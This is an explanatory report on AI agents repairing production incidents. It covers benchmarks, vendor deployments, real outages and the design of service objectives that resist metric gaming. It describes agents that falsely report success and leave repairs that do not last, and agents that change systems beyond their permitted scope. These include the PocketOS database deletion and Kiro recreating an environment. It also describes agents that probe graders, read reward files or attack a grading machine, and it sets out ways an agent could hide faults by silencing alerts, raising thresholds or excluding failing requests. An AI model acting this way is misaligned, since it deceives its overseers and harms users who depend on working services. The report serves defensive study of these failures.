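*Incident-Arena*, released in autumn 2026, has 20 tasks on three applications: Frappe ERP, a business-management system; Saleor, an online-shop platform; and a chat service modelled on Slack. Each task starts its application on a fresh Kubernetes cluster, sends it steady traffic and introduces one to three faults. The agent can read metrics and logs but can make changes only through a few limited interfaces. It has an hour to repair the faults and declare that it has finished.

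A run passes only if it clears two gates. The outcome gate measures goodput, latency and the error rate for three minutes while fresh traffic continues. The researchers set the acceptable ranges beforehand by measuring the healthy application. The safety gate restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger, then confirms that the repair is still in place. It also checks that the agent made only changes the task permits and left protected data and safeguards intact.

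The safety gate is meant to stop shortcuts that could clear an alert, such as flushing queues, disabling traffic and granting overly broad permissions. Flushing a queue ends the delay by deleting customers' waiting jobs. Disabling traffic removes the requests that would have failed. Giving a program unlimited access to a database clears a permission error but removes a protection.

No language model grades the agents, and the agents cannot see the checks. For every task, the researchers confirmed that a scripted correct repair passes and that doing nothing fails. The gate rejects any change outside the permitted list, so it can catch shortcuts nobody anticipated, but it would also reject a sound repair the designers had not thought of.

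### Repairs that did not last

The researchers tested ten combinations of model and agent software, with three attempts per task at each available reasoning setting, totaling 3,000 runs. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, 59% across all its settings, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 54%. The paper reports 1,948 failures in its text, but its results tables imply 1,861. The failure classes below are based on the text, and one run can belong to several.

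| Reason for failure | Runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The fault, or damage it had caused, was still there | 809 | 42% |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 | 40% |
| The agent declared success while the service was outside its limits | 756 | 39% |
| The agent changed something the task did not permit | 448 | 23% |
| The agent never declared that it had finished | 317 | 16% |

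The 782 repairs that did not last come closest to gaming. Each change was in place when the agent declared success, so a checker that ran only at that moment could have accepted it. A simple way to produce such a repair is to change a setting in a running program but not in the file the program reads at startup. The service recovers, but the fault returns at the next restart.

In the 756 early declarations, by contrast, the indicators had not recovered. The agents could have seen this in the service's metrics but did not check. A simple alert would have caught many of these errors.

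The number of runs that passed the outcome gate but failed the safety gate would best measure how often healthy indicators hid a bad repair. *Incident-Arena* includes a table of both gates' results, but the table's totals conflict with the paper's text, so it can't reliably provide this number.

In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between restoring a service and completing the whole task. They gave 18 combinations of agent and model 12 tasks, such as recovering a damaged database or restoring power to a server. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair would survive a restart or a reapplied configuration, and only 38.9% of the checks on cleaning up afterwards. These figures cover different sets of tasks, and only two tasks had cleanup checks. The best combination, Claude Fable 5 with Claude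 Code, completed every part of the task in 77.8% of its attempts.

One of the two cleanup tasks came from a real incident at a university computing center. After engineers rebuilt a server, its new identity no longer matched the record in a central registry, which blocked users' traffic. Some agents saw a summary status of "approved" and stopped without checking the underlying keys, leaving the mismatch in place. Stronger agents restored the traffic but did not remove a marker showing that the incident was still open; only one run in 54 did.

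The leftover marker does not immediately harm users, and some agents may not have known that closing the incident was part of the job, because they could not see the checks. The "approved" status is more relevant to gaming, because those agents accepted the status in place of the condition it was supposed to represent. According to Gao and colleagues, the failures they studied share a common mechanism, in which agents stop at a visible sign of success.

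### Correct fixes in runs that failed

Agents in *Incident-Arena* took their first correct action quickly, at a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 runs, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed.

Of the 672 runs that failed, 340 failed only the outcome gate. In some, the agent stopped while a queue was still draining or a service was restarting. More often, the fault had already caused damage, such as duplicate records, that kept the indicators outside their limits until someone cleared it. Another 329 runs failed a safety check, often because the agent kept making changes after a correct fix. In 145 cases, it moved a maintenance window to a time that was still unsafe. In 38, it corrected a limit on database connections and then raised it too far.

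Incomplete repairs led to the clearest false reports. Twelve of the tasks contain more than one fault, and in 595 runs of them the agent carried out only part of the reference solution. It declared the work complete in 549 of those runs, but only 15 of the 595 passed. Fixing only one fault may improve the service enough to look like success. Agents tested on SREGym similarly tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly.

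Runs in which the agent declared success soon after its last correct action did better than the rest:

| Time from last correct action to declaration | Runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 minutes | 441 | 72% |
| 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 60% |
| 10 minutes or more | 143 | 19% |

The researchers conclude that agents should test the service under load and then leave a correct fix alone. Task difficulty does not explain the pattern, because quick declarations also did better within 11 of the 12 tasks with enough runs to compare. But even within a task, an agent whose repair works sees the service recover and stops, while one whose repair left damage sees continuing errors and keeps working. Telling agents to stop sooner would not help those whose repairs left damage.

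More reasoning made little difference to the pass rate. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, an increase small enough to be chance, while the cost of a run more than doubled.

### Changes outside the permitted scope

In most of the 448 runs with forbidden changes in *Incident-Arena*, the agent's change was not close to an allowed one. In 261 of the 439 runs with detailed records, the agent changed a setting in a different part of the system from the fault. In 57, it changed the right setting but went past the allowed limit, and in 51 it altered protected database settings.

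A change that goes too far can still improve the indicators. Raising a database's connection limit, for example, may clear errors immediately but allow more simultaneous work than the database can handle. A three-minute test might never reach that load, which is a good reason to enforce the limit directly.

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery and safe recovery separately on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, in 848 automated runs across 106 scenarios. The systems diagnosed the fault correctly in 32.7% of runs, achieved the required outcome in 19.6%, and met both the outcome and safety requirements in 12.4%. More than a third of the runs that achieved the required outcome were therefore unsafe.

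Human database administrators passed safely in 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. Agents therefore did not have to break the safety rules to complete the tasks. Two of the systems used GPT-5.5, which is older than the leading models in *Incident-Arena*, so current agents may do better.

Agents can also exceed their scope because they misunderstand what the operator wants. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 routine operations, such as deleting an old code branch or silencing a known alert on a development system. The instruction for each operation is written in 32 ways, which differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The system and the correct action stay the same across all 32.

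The researchers tested five combinations of agent software and small or older models. Depending on the combination, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted affected the wrong target or went further than necessary. The range is 27.0% to 46.3% when the total includes runs in which the agent asked a question, declined or stopped without acting.

Vague targets did the most harm. In runs where the agent acted, it did only the right thing 67.9% of the time with a fully named target and 8.6% with the vaguest one. Agents were almost as likely to act on shared or production systems, where a mistake would spread to others (64.0% of runs), as on contained systems (65.5%).

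Operations on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring had the highest rate of overreach, at 77.2% of runs, though Ji and colleagues treat this only as a trend because the category is small. The category includes silencing alerts and shortening log retention. An agent that silences a whole group of alerts when an operator asked it to silence one makes the service look healthier than it is. That would count as gaming, but the published rate covers the whole category and does not show how often this mistake occurred.

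### Correct diagnoses followed by wrong repairs

SREGym's results showed that agents can fix faults they have misdiagnosed. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) found that they also often fail to fix faults they have diagnosed correctly. Its framework, R2Act, gives a language model the logs, metrics and other records from one of 302 faults in a demonstration web shop. The model names the cause and proposes a repair, specifying the operation, its target and any necessary details.

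The best results came from models that also received retrieved reference material. They named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases but proposed a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a model correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, 39.5% to 62.0% of its repairs were invalid.

The gap was widest for faults in DNS, the system that translates service names into network addresses. All five models usually identified the affected service, but none proposed a valid repair for any of these faults. Restarting the service would not help, because the faulty lookup rule would remain. Many plans failed partly because they left out a required detail, the dependency that needed repair. A human operator might fill that in, but an automated system could not act on the plan without it.

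Qi and colleagues also recreated all 302 faults and carried out the repairs proposed by one of the models, Qwen. All 146 of its valid repairs restored the service. The published results do not include how often the invalid repairs appeared to work. That number would be more useful for studying gaming, because a restart that clears the symptoms for the 75 seconds of the test could satisfy an alert without removing the fault.

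R2Act also gives the model no chance to learn from a failed repair. An agent on a live system might see that its restart had no effect and try again, so these error rates probably overstate how often such an agent would finish with the wrong action.

### Many faults at once

Operators often handle several problems at once, which leaves them less time to confirm each repair. *SRE-Marathon* recreates this by introducing about 60 overlapping faults in an hour, followed by half an hour with no new ones. It starts the agent every two minutes with the full history of alerts and the agent's own saved notes. The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes. A repair generally counts only if the agent acts before then and the symptoms clear and stay clear.

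The benchmark's score gives equal credit for three stages:

score = 100 × average over all faults of (grouped + located + repaired) / 3

"Grouped" is 1 if the agent matched one of the fault's alerts to an incident, and "located" is 1 if it also named the service and component responsible. "Repaired" counts only if the first two stages succeeded. Attempting a forbidden operation halves the total. An agent that grouped the alerts for every fault and did nothing else would score 33.3.

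The best of ten methods scored 41.3, and none repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. The benchmark also counts failed and slow user requests and compares the counts with those from a run in which no agent acted. The table gives four of the results.

| Method | Score | Faults repaired | Failed or slow requests, compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based alert grouping with Kimi K2.5 | 41.3 | 1.7% | 92% |
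| Fixed runbook with no language model | 33.5 | 2.4% | 111% |
| One plan per call from retrieved data, Kimi K2.5 | 23.5 | 0% | 151% |
| OpsMem, a diagnosis method, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0 | 0% | 77% |

A runbook earned the second-highest score, even though it left users slightly worse off than no action. The third method increased the number of bad requests by half and still outscored OpsMem, which gave users the best results. The score is therefore a poor guide to user experience, since most of it comes from describing faults. But each result averages runs on only three applications, so some of the differences in user experience may be due to chance. The low repair rates are more consistent, though a tight budget and the use of two inexpensive models probably contributed to them.

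As the load increased, agents also reported more without doing much more. One agent's reports rose from 3.9 to 35.5 per call, while no method averaged more than 5.3 system-changing actions per call in any ten-minute period. Every call included the whole alert history, so agents had more to report each time. This is a simpler explanation for the increase than an attempt to appear productive.

Slow repairs also lost credit. In one case, Claude Code identified the affected service but tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark rejected. It then rolled the service back two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, which was too late for the repair to take effect.

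No agent attempted any of the forbidden operations, which included reading secrets and editing the benchmark's rules. This is weak evidence of restraint, because none of the agents' 19 tools performs those operations. Agents had more freedom over where to act, and in the worst case 34.9% of their actions fell outside the part of the system affected by the incident.

### Reporting success when no repair could hold

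*Incident-Arena* includes a separate stress test of whether a false report could get past its checks. In a modified version of one Frappe task, a process beyond the agent's reach restored the database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent had to state whether it had resolved the fault. The diagnosis check accepted "resolved" as a sufficient answer, so only the outcome checks could prevent a false report from passing.

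One combination of model and agent software attempted the original and modified tasks 17 times each. On the original, it repaired the fault every time and reported this correctly. On the modified task, it reported the fault as unresolved in 6 runs and falsely reported it as resolved in the other 11, all of which failed the outcome checks.

The researchers then read the output of the agent's tools to see what evidence the agent had before each false report. Each time, it had tested its repair by writing to the database, and the write had succeeded because it ran in the one second before the fault returned. The researchers found no false report that followed evidence of the fault persisting, so they describe the reports as overconfident.

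This reading is persuasive. The agent's latest evidence supported its report, so the report does not look like a knowing shortcut. The mistake was to treat one successful write as proof of a lasting repair, when another write two seconds later would have failed. An agent might avoid a second test because it expects a bad result, but nothing in the researchers' account suggests that this one did.

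The result is weak evidence of how common such overconfidence is. Eleven false reports in 17 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%, and the test covered only one agent and one unusual fault. The researchers present the result as evidence about their checks rather than about agents. The 549 incomplete repairs that agents declared complete are better evidence that premature confidence is widespread, though the researchers did not establish what the agents knew in each of those runs.

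Waiting longer before declaring success would have exposed the false repairs in the stress test, but how long is long enough depends on the fault. In Mace's example of a bad release spreading between servers, the errors took half an hour to return.

### Evidence of deliberate exploitation

In the main experiment, the researchers looked for deliberate exploitation by asking language models to rate each run from 0 to 1 for suspicious behavior. Runs that scored at least 0.3 received a flag, which could mean only that the agent had searched for solution files. Runs that scored 0.85 or more went into an "exploit" tier, for strategies intended to pass the checks instead of repairing the fault, such as intentionally substituting a temporary recovery for a lasting one.

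Four models served as judges, and all four scored 2,272 of the 3,000 runs:

| Judge | Runs with any flag | Runs in the exploit tier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

The judges often disagreed about how to categorize a run. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra chose the same category only 44% of the time, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.12, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The pair that agreed most had a kappa of 0.67. Judges agreed more on how to rank runs by suspiciousness, so much of their disagreement was about where one category ended and the next began. *Incident-Arena* does not establish which judge was most accurate.

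Even the highest estimate, 3.2%, is about 73 runs, far fewer than the 549 in which agents declared an incomplete repair complete. But the comparison omits 728 runs, mostly because at least one judge refused to score them. If the judges were more likely to refuse runs that resembled hacking, the remaining sample would understate how often hacking occurred.

There is clearer evidence of agents targeting the tests themselves. In an earlier version of the *Incident-Arena* tasks, which omitted some submission requirements, an agent using Claude Opus 5 attacked the machine that graded its work instead of completing the task.

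Gao and colleagues found milder examples. A language model reviewed 16,511 commands from 515 runs, and the researchers kept 27 of the commands it flagged. Of these, 22 probed the grading system, 19 of them on a single database-recovery task. Most only listed directories or collected tests, but one combination of agent and model ran the grading script and read the reward files. Another combination downloaded the published solution twice.

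The other five flagged commands were shortcuts on the system under repair. Three involved destroying data or resetting a server to make it rejoin its group, and two switched off a security feature across seven machines because one of its rules was in the way. The commands alone do not show whether the agents knew of a narrower fix. The logs are incomplete, and the researchers have no full record of which commands the reviewing model examined and cleared, so the remaining runs may also contain commands that should have been flagged.

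## Reports from agents deployed in production

Companies usually give agents on live services much less freedom than benchmarks do. In SREGym, an agent can change the test system with an administrator's ordinary tools, but many of the agents that companies described in 2026 can only read data and recommend a fix. Most published figures on these agents come from the companies that build or sell them, often in announcements meant to attract customers.

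### What the agents may do

The engineers who run the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, use Kiro itself to investigate alarms. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. When an alarm opens a ticket, a dispatcher program starts a new agent session with read-only access to the team's AWS accounts. The agent posts a diagnosis on the ticket and links each claim to the query behind it. It completes about 250 investigations a month, in a median time of 13.6 minutes.

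The agent is not allowed to resolve tickets or change their severity. It can draft code fixes and new alarm thresholds, but an engineer must review them. These restrictions matter because closing tickets, downgrading them and raising thresholds would be the easiest ways to make the team's queue look healthier without helping anyone.

Other companies limit their agents differently. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, says its agent makes no changes to production systems. *Earning the Right to Act*, from the legal-services company LegalZoom, describes an agent that drafts corrections to customers' records and posts them in a chat thread, where a support engineer approves or rejects them. In a setup that AWS describes, the agent submits its fix as a pull request, which a developer must approve before it reaches production. LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for releasing software gradually,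 uses a second agent for the first check. That agent compares the repair plan with the original alert and either approves the plan or rejects it and refers it to a person.

The vendor NeuBird promises that a human approves every action that changes a system. But its president told SiliconANGLE that its new product can roll out a security patch with customers' "approvals and gates in a matter of milliseconds to seconds" (Stevens, 2026, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*). Nobody can review a patch in milliseconds, so either the figure leaves out the wait for approval or customers approve some kinds of change in advance.

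A few agents have more freedom. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's system for building and testing code fails. During a new service's first few days, the agent studies the incoming alerts, suggests new rules and adjusts those that are too broad or too narrow. It also decides whether an alert can wait until morning. One example rule wakes an engineer if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a planned deployment, so a rate of 1.9% could last all night without waking anyone.

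That may be a sensible cutoff for an internal system. But an agent that helps set the cutoff and decides whom to wake has much of the access it would need to hide a fault. Anthropic requires a person to approve every code change before it merges, which covers most of the agent's fixes. A separate agent, running with one engineer's permissions, automatically turns new features up or down while it watches for problems.

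Cognition's customers also appear to let Devin Oncall act alone in some cases. According to Rachleff and colleagues, it handled half of the incidents at the investment platform AngelList from start to finish. At Reducto, a document-processing company, it often fixes medium-severity problems, or prepares and tests a code change, before paging an engineer. Both are vendor claims, and the launch announcement does not describe the fixes.

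In November, Honeycomb (2026) launched agents that work toward goals set by each team and, according to the company, act only within set limits. APMdigest reports that an earlier Honeycomb feature automatically starts an investigation when an alert fires or a service is using up its error budget. If a team made an SLO the agent's goal, the most important limit would be on the agent's ability to edit the SLO.

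### Good at searching, weaker on causes

Anthropic's reliability engineers use Claude to investigate when Claude stops working. In a March 2026 talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, one of these engineers, Palcuie, says that Claude cannot yet replace a person on call. He considers it superhuman at collecting evidence but unreliable at interpreting it.

His best example of its strengths comes from New Year's Eve, when some requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began failing with code 500. Claude traced the errors to a bug that appeared when a request contained exactly 22 images. It then found that these requests came from about 200 accounts that had all started that night, part of a batch of roughly 4,000 with the same email pattern. Most of the 4,000 had never sent a request, and Claude concluded that the real problem was fraud.

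Palcuie says he would have reported the bug to another team and stopped there. Fixing only the bug would have let the fraudulent requests succeed, so the success rate would have risen while the abuse continued.

Palcuie's main example of failure involves the KV cache, where Claude's servers store intermediate results so that they don't have to process the same text again. When the servers lose this cache, they have to reprocess many prompts at once, and the extra work causes errors. On his graphs, requests roughly double at the moment the errors appear. Claude read this as a rise in demand and recommended adding servers, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He says that writing the correction into Claude's standing instructions fixes this case, but that Claude will still confuse correlation with cause in others.

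An agent with permission to add servers could act on that diagnosis. If the new servers absorbed the extra work, the errors would stop and the incident would look resolved, but nobody would know why the cache had failed, and the company would be paying for servers it did not need. The agent would have made a mistake rather than knowingly taken a shortcut, but an error-based SLO would be met in either case.

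The Kiro team describes a similar alarm with a better outcome. Errors on a new model looked like a capacity shortage affecting the whole model. The agent matched each error to the group of servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% came from two groups. This pointed to uneven quotas and led the team to a hidden bug in another system. The agent may have done better because it had a record linking each error to a location, whereas Palcuie's graph showed only two lines rising together. Models also improved in the five months between the talk and Somarouthu's account. Confusing correlation with cause is still one of the errors that Devin Oncall's reviewing agent looks for.

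Agents can also record wrong conclusions in incident documents. Palcuie finds that Claude's draft post-mortems tend to settle on one cause when several contributed. His team tells Claude to insert a to-do note wherever it is uncertain, and treats the document as unofficial until someone has resolved every note. Anthropic's build-system agent automatically adds entries to its log of past incidents and reads the log at the start of each investigation. A wrong entry could therefore mislead later investigations, as well as an auditor, who would be relying on the agent's own account of whether its repair had worked.

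### The measures used to judge them

Companies mostly describe the benefits of these agents as time saved and work avoided. Cognition promotes one of its incident-response templates as a way to shorten "mean time to investigation". Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* advertises an assistant that found a root cause 3.5 times faster. The table gives a hypothetical example of each common measure improving without better service for users.

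| Measure | Reported use | How it could improve without better service |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first diagnosis | Median of 14 minutes for Anthropic's build-system agent | The agent posts an untested guess after two minutes, and engineers pursue the wrong cause |
| Time to resolve | Rachleff and colleagues report the fastest mitigation on SREGym-Lite | The agent restarts a leaking program every hour and closes a new incident each time |
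| Root causes identified | 3.5 times as many at AngelList as with its previous tool | The agent names the right cause more often, but its repairs still fail |
| Pages avoided | Reducto says its engineers mostly no longer get paged | The agent raises the paging threshold above the current error rate |
| Incidents closed without a person | 50% at AngelList | The agent opens and closes extra incidents that needed no action |
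| Alerts handled | Thousands a day across Devin Oncall's customers | A faulty alert keeps firing, and the agent keeps dismissing it |

Restarting a service instead of repairing it can greatly reduce the measured time to resolve. Suppose a memory leak stops a service completely, and finding and repairing the leak takes two hours. An agent could instead restart the program in five minutes, close the incident, and do the same each time the leak stops the service again an hour later. After 24 restarts, users have had two hours of failures, the same as during a repair, and the leak is still there. But the mean time to resolve is five minutes instead of 120.

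The share of incidents closed without a person depends on how many easy incidents the total includes. If a company has 20 incidents in a month and the agent closes ten, its share is 50%. If the agent also opens and closes 20 trivial ones, its share rises to 30 out of 40, or 75%, but people still have to resolve the same ten difficult incidents. Devin Oncall can open incidents itself, but Rachleff and colleagues describe it using this ability well at Reducto, where it reported a real problem long before the company's own alerts fired.

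None of these measures counts the user requests that failed or were answered late. The closest is an unquantified claim that Devin's early warning at Reducto "dramatically" reduced the incident's impact.

*What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, proposes focusing less on recovery speed and more on preventing incidents. This would remove the incentive to restart the leaking program every hour. But an incident count depends on what people and agents decide to report. The Kiro team's agents share a tracker so that ten agents investigating the same fault send the responsible team one ticket instead of ten. This is sensible, but the number of tickets can then fall by 90% with no change in the service.

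### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026 while a coding agent was working in its staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry identifies the agent as Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent ran into an obstacle and decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the account the AI Incident Database reproduces.

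Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's explanation. The agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send the deletion command. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the older programming interface the agent used carried it out immediately. The command also made the volume's backups appear to be gone.

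The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway later recovered all the data, which Crane confirmed in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours.

The deletion was an overbroad action, not gaming. The agent was doing a programming task with no service-level target, and the deletion made the service visibly worse instead of making an indicator look better. Crane's and Railway's accounts do not establish whether the agent knew that the volume held production data.

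The incident is still relevant to SRE agents because a single call did all the damage. An agent that read data 999 times and then made that call would have a record of 99.9% reads, higher than the Kiro agent's. Read-only credentials protect the Kiro team, and the percentage of reads alone would be little reassurance.

### The Amazon outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week. One of them kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices and account details for about six hours. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Fortune (2026), an internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" related partly to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the briefing, also reported that someone deleted the reference to generative AI before managers met to discuss the outages, according to *Amazon puts humans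 further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

Amazon disputes much of this and says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims. According to Amazon, none of the incidents involved code written by AI, and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, Amazon says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which understates the tool's role, although the engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the wiki directly. Amazon does not identify which of the four incidents this was.

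Amazon attributes the mistake to both the tool, which gave advice, and the engineer, who made the change. Neither Amazon nor the press reports suggest that any person or agent was trying to improve an indicator.

In an earlier outage, an agent came closer to acting alone. In December 2025, an AWS service that helps customers track their spending failed in one region. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let the agent Kiro make changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says no customers contacted it about the interruption. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization by default, but the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

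Both versions could be true, since Kiro could have chosen the action and the role could have allowed it. If so, this was another overbroad action. AWS responded by requiring a second person to review access to production.

### Why these accounts contain no gaming

None of these accounts describes a deployed agent that silenced an alert, loosened a threshold or shed traffic to meet a target. For agents that can only read data, narrow permissions are enough to explain this. New Relic's agent could not shed traffic, so its record is no evidence of what it would do with more access.

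Human approval is a weaker explanation. A reviewer would probably stop an agent from switching off an alert during an outage, but a small change to a threshold is harder to judge. The Kiro team lists a badly tuned alarm among the ordinary reasons for an alert, so raising a threshold will often be correct. An engineer who has approved 20 good proposals may not look closely at the next. The claim that people "rubber-stamp AI suggestions" appears in conference slides published by USENIX, a computing association, but without a measured rate.

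It is also possible that nobody has looked. Several of the measures used to judge these agents would improve if an agent hid faults, and a hidden fault attracts less attention than a deleted database. Companies also control what they publish. If the Financial Times is right about the deleted reference at Amazon, a mention of AI can be removed even from an internal account before most people see it. CNCF recommends recording the data an agent read, the explanations it rejected, the action it took and the result. The Kiro team already logs every step its agent takes, so it could check those logs for shortcuts the agent knew it was taking.

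Finally, the behavior may be rare, as the low estimates of deliberate exploitation in *Incident-Arena* suggest. Agents do sometimes work around restrictions outside benchmarks for operations work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases such as Claude using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool, though none involved alerts or traffic.

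Even if agents rarely took shortcuts knowingly, rarity alone would not keep the number at zero. If agents handled 2,000 alerts a day and knowingly took a shortcut on one in 10,000, they would do so about 73 times a year. Permissions or reviewers might prevent most of these shortcuts, and the rest could easily go unnoticed.

Narrow permissions are therefore the best explanation for the lack of reported gaming by most of the agents described here. They explain less about the few that act alone, such as Google's AI Operator on minor incidents and Devin Oncall at AngelList. For those, it is at least as plausible that operators haven't checked for gaming as that the agents behaved well. The operators could find out by sampling the alerts that an agent closed or adjusted and counting the user requests that failed over the following day.

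## Designing objectives that resist gaming

An operator can make gaming harder by changing what an objective counts or by restricting what the remediation system can change. Changing what is counted addresses blind feedback and incomplete objectives, while restrictions matter more for an agent that can look for gaps on its own. Much of the support for these defences is engineering advice backed by one or two incidents, and the most useful controlled experiments come from fields other than operations.

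### Counting refusals and timeouts as failures

A service can't meet its objective by turning users away if every refused or timed-out request counts as a failure, whatever status code the server returns. In the earlier example of a server that receives 1,300 requests a second and refuses 400, the success rate under this rule is 69% instead of 100%. The rule is easy to apply where a load balancer already records refusals. According to Yanacek, Amazon treats each refusal as a loss of availability, records the affected client and operation, and sets alarms for any significant volume of refusals.

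A controller scored this way might stop shedding requests when it should shed them. Suppose again that the server can finish 1,000 requests a second and that clients give up after one second. If the server accepts everything, the 4,333 requests that arrive in the first 3.3 seconds get answers in time, and later ones do not. If it sheds, 900 requests a second get answers in time for as long as the surge lasts. Accepting everything therefore gives the better score for the first 4.8 seconds. After a minute, however, shedding has produced 54,000 timely answers, compared with 4,333 from accepting everything. A controller would therefore learn to shed if it were scored every minute, but not if it were scored every three seconds.

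The score also has to count late answers as failures. Otherwise a system that accepted every request would score 1,000 successes a second and one that shed load would score only 900, even though clients had stopped waiting for nearly all of the 1,000 answers.

Strict counting fails when a refusal leaves no record, as happened in the Pokémon GO overload.

### Measuring closer to the user

After that overload, Google and Niantic concluded that they should measure nearer to the user. This would also catch requests that are lost on the way to a server or wait in a network buffer before the server starts timing them, but it takes more work. In an example from Google, server logs are available immediately, while test programs that load the page from outside take weeks to set up and adding measurement code to the page takes months. The service that collects reports from the page also has to be reliable.

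The load balancer is often a sensible compromise for where to measure. Google Cloud's *Using Cloud Load Balancing metrics* describes two latency measurements. One runs from when the load balancer receives a request until the client acknowledges the last byte of the reply. The other covers only the time between the load balancer and the server behind it. An objective based on the shorter measurement would miss delays in delivering the reply to the user.

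Client-side measurement also misses some failures, because a page that never loads can't report its failure. Amazon measures availability and latency at both the client and the server during load tests, and a running service can also compare the two. If browsers report 10,000 attempts and the load balancer recorded 9,000, 1,000 were lost in between.

Even complete records can mislead if users stop trying during an outage or their software retries constantly. Hauer and colleagues developed a metric called user-uptime to correct for this. It uses each person's own requests as tests of the service. If a request succeeds, the time until that person's next request counts as uptime. If it fails, the time counts as downtime. The metric ignores gaps longer than a cutoff, which is 30 minutes for Gmail, because the person has probably gone away. The result is:

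user-uptime = total uptime of all users / (total uptime + total downtime of all users)

Under user-uptime, a person who sends a thousand requests in an hour therefore counts no more than one who sends ten, if both were active for the same time. In simulations with 10,000 users and a 15-minute outage in one hour, user-uptime was close to the correct 75% whether or not users retried, while the ordinary success rate fell below 75% when they did. Google also calculates user-uptime for the worst minute, the worst hour and so on up to the worst month or quarter, so that a good average doesn't hide a long outage. Pinterest also adopted user-uptime, after finding that success rate made changes in users' experience hard to measure (Mukherji, 2021, *User Uptime in Practice*).

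Google took about a year to introduce the metric across its office applications, and spent most of that time deciding which operations to include. The metric's inactivity cutoff can also hide downtime. If a user's request fails at 10:00 and they return at 10:45, no downtime is added because the 45 minutes count as inactivity. Hauer and colleagues found that longer cutoffs made no significant difference to their results, but an outage that drives people away for an hour could still look mild.

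### Checking speed, volume and correctness together

A remediation system can easily improve any one of the common indicators, but doing so usually worsens another. Refusing requests lowers latency but also lowers goodput. Returning an empty page protects both but fails a check of the page's content. Operators can therefore make gaming harder by requiring several indicators to be acceptable at the same time.

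Google suggests setting more than one latency threshold, such as 90% of requests within 100 ms and 99% within 400 ms. With only the first, a service could meet its objective however slow the other 10% of requests are. A separate indicator for full-quality responses would show when a shop search meets its time limit by leaving out part of the catalogue.

Correctness is harder to measure. Google describes how an operator can either send in data with a known right answer and check the output, or recalculate a sample of real results by a slower, independent method. Stratus's simulated requests exposed the hotel-booking fault that a health check had missed, but they would not have caught a wrong price on a page that loaded normally.

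Probes catch large failures much sooner than small ones. One probe a minute makes 1,440 a day. If 0.1% of answers are wrong at random, the chance that at least one probe gets a wrong answer during the day is:

1 − 0.999^1,440 ≈ 76%

A probe that uses a small account cannot detect a fault that affects only customers with very large accounts. Hauer and colleagues say that years of effort at Google had not produced test traffic that fully represented real use.

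An agent can also game the probes: if it repaired only the account used for testing, it would pass every check. Making probes look like ordinary traffic helps, but Honeycomb recommends labelling test requests so that an objective can exclude them. Any program that can read the label can then identify the tests. It is safer for the monitoring system to keep a private list of test accounts and remove their requests from the totals afterwards.

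### Deciding in advance which requests count

A remediation system that can label requests as load tests could apply that label to failing requests, which would exclude them from the objective's calculation. The objective therefore needs to define eligible requests by criteria the system can't influence.

Some published examples fall short of this. Google Cloud shows how to exclude all replies with codes from 400 to 499 from the total because they may be the client's fault. That range includes code 429, the usual reply when a server refuses excess traffic. In the earlier example, the 400 refusals would be excluded, leaving 900 successes out of 900. An operator who copies the filter for a good reason unintentionally creates the gap.

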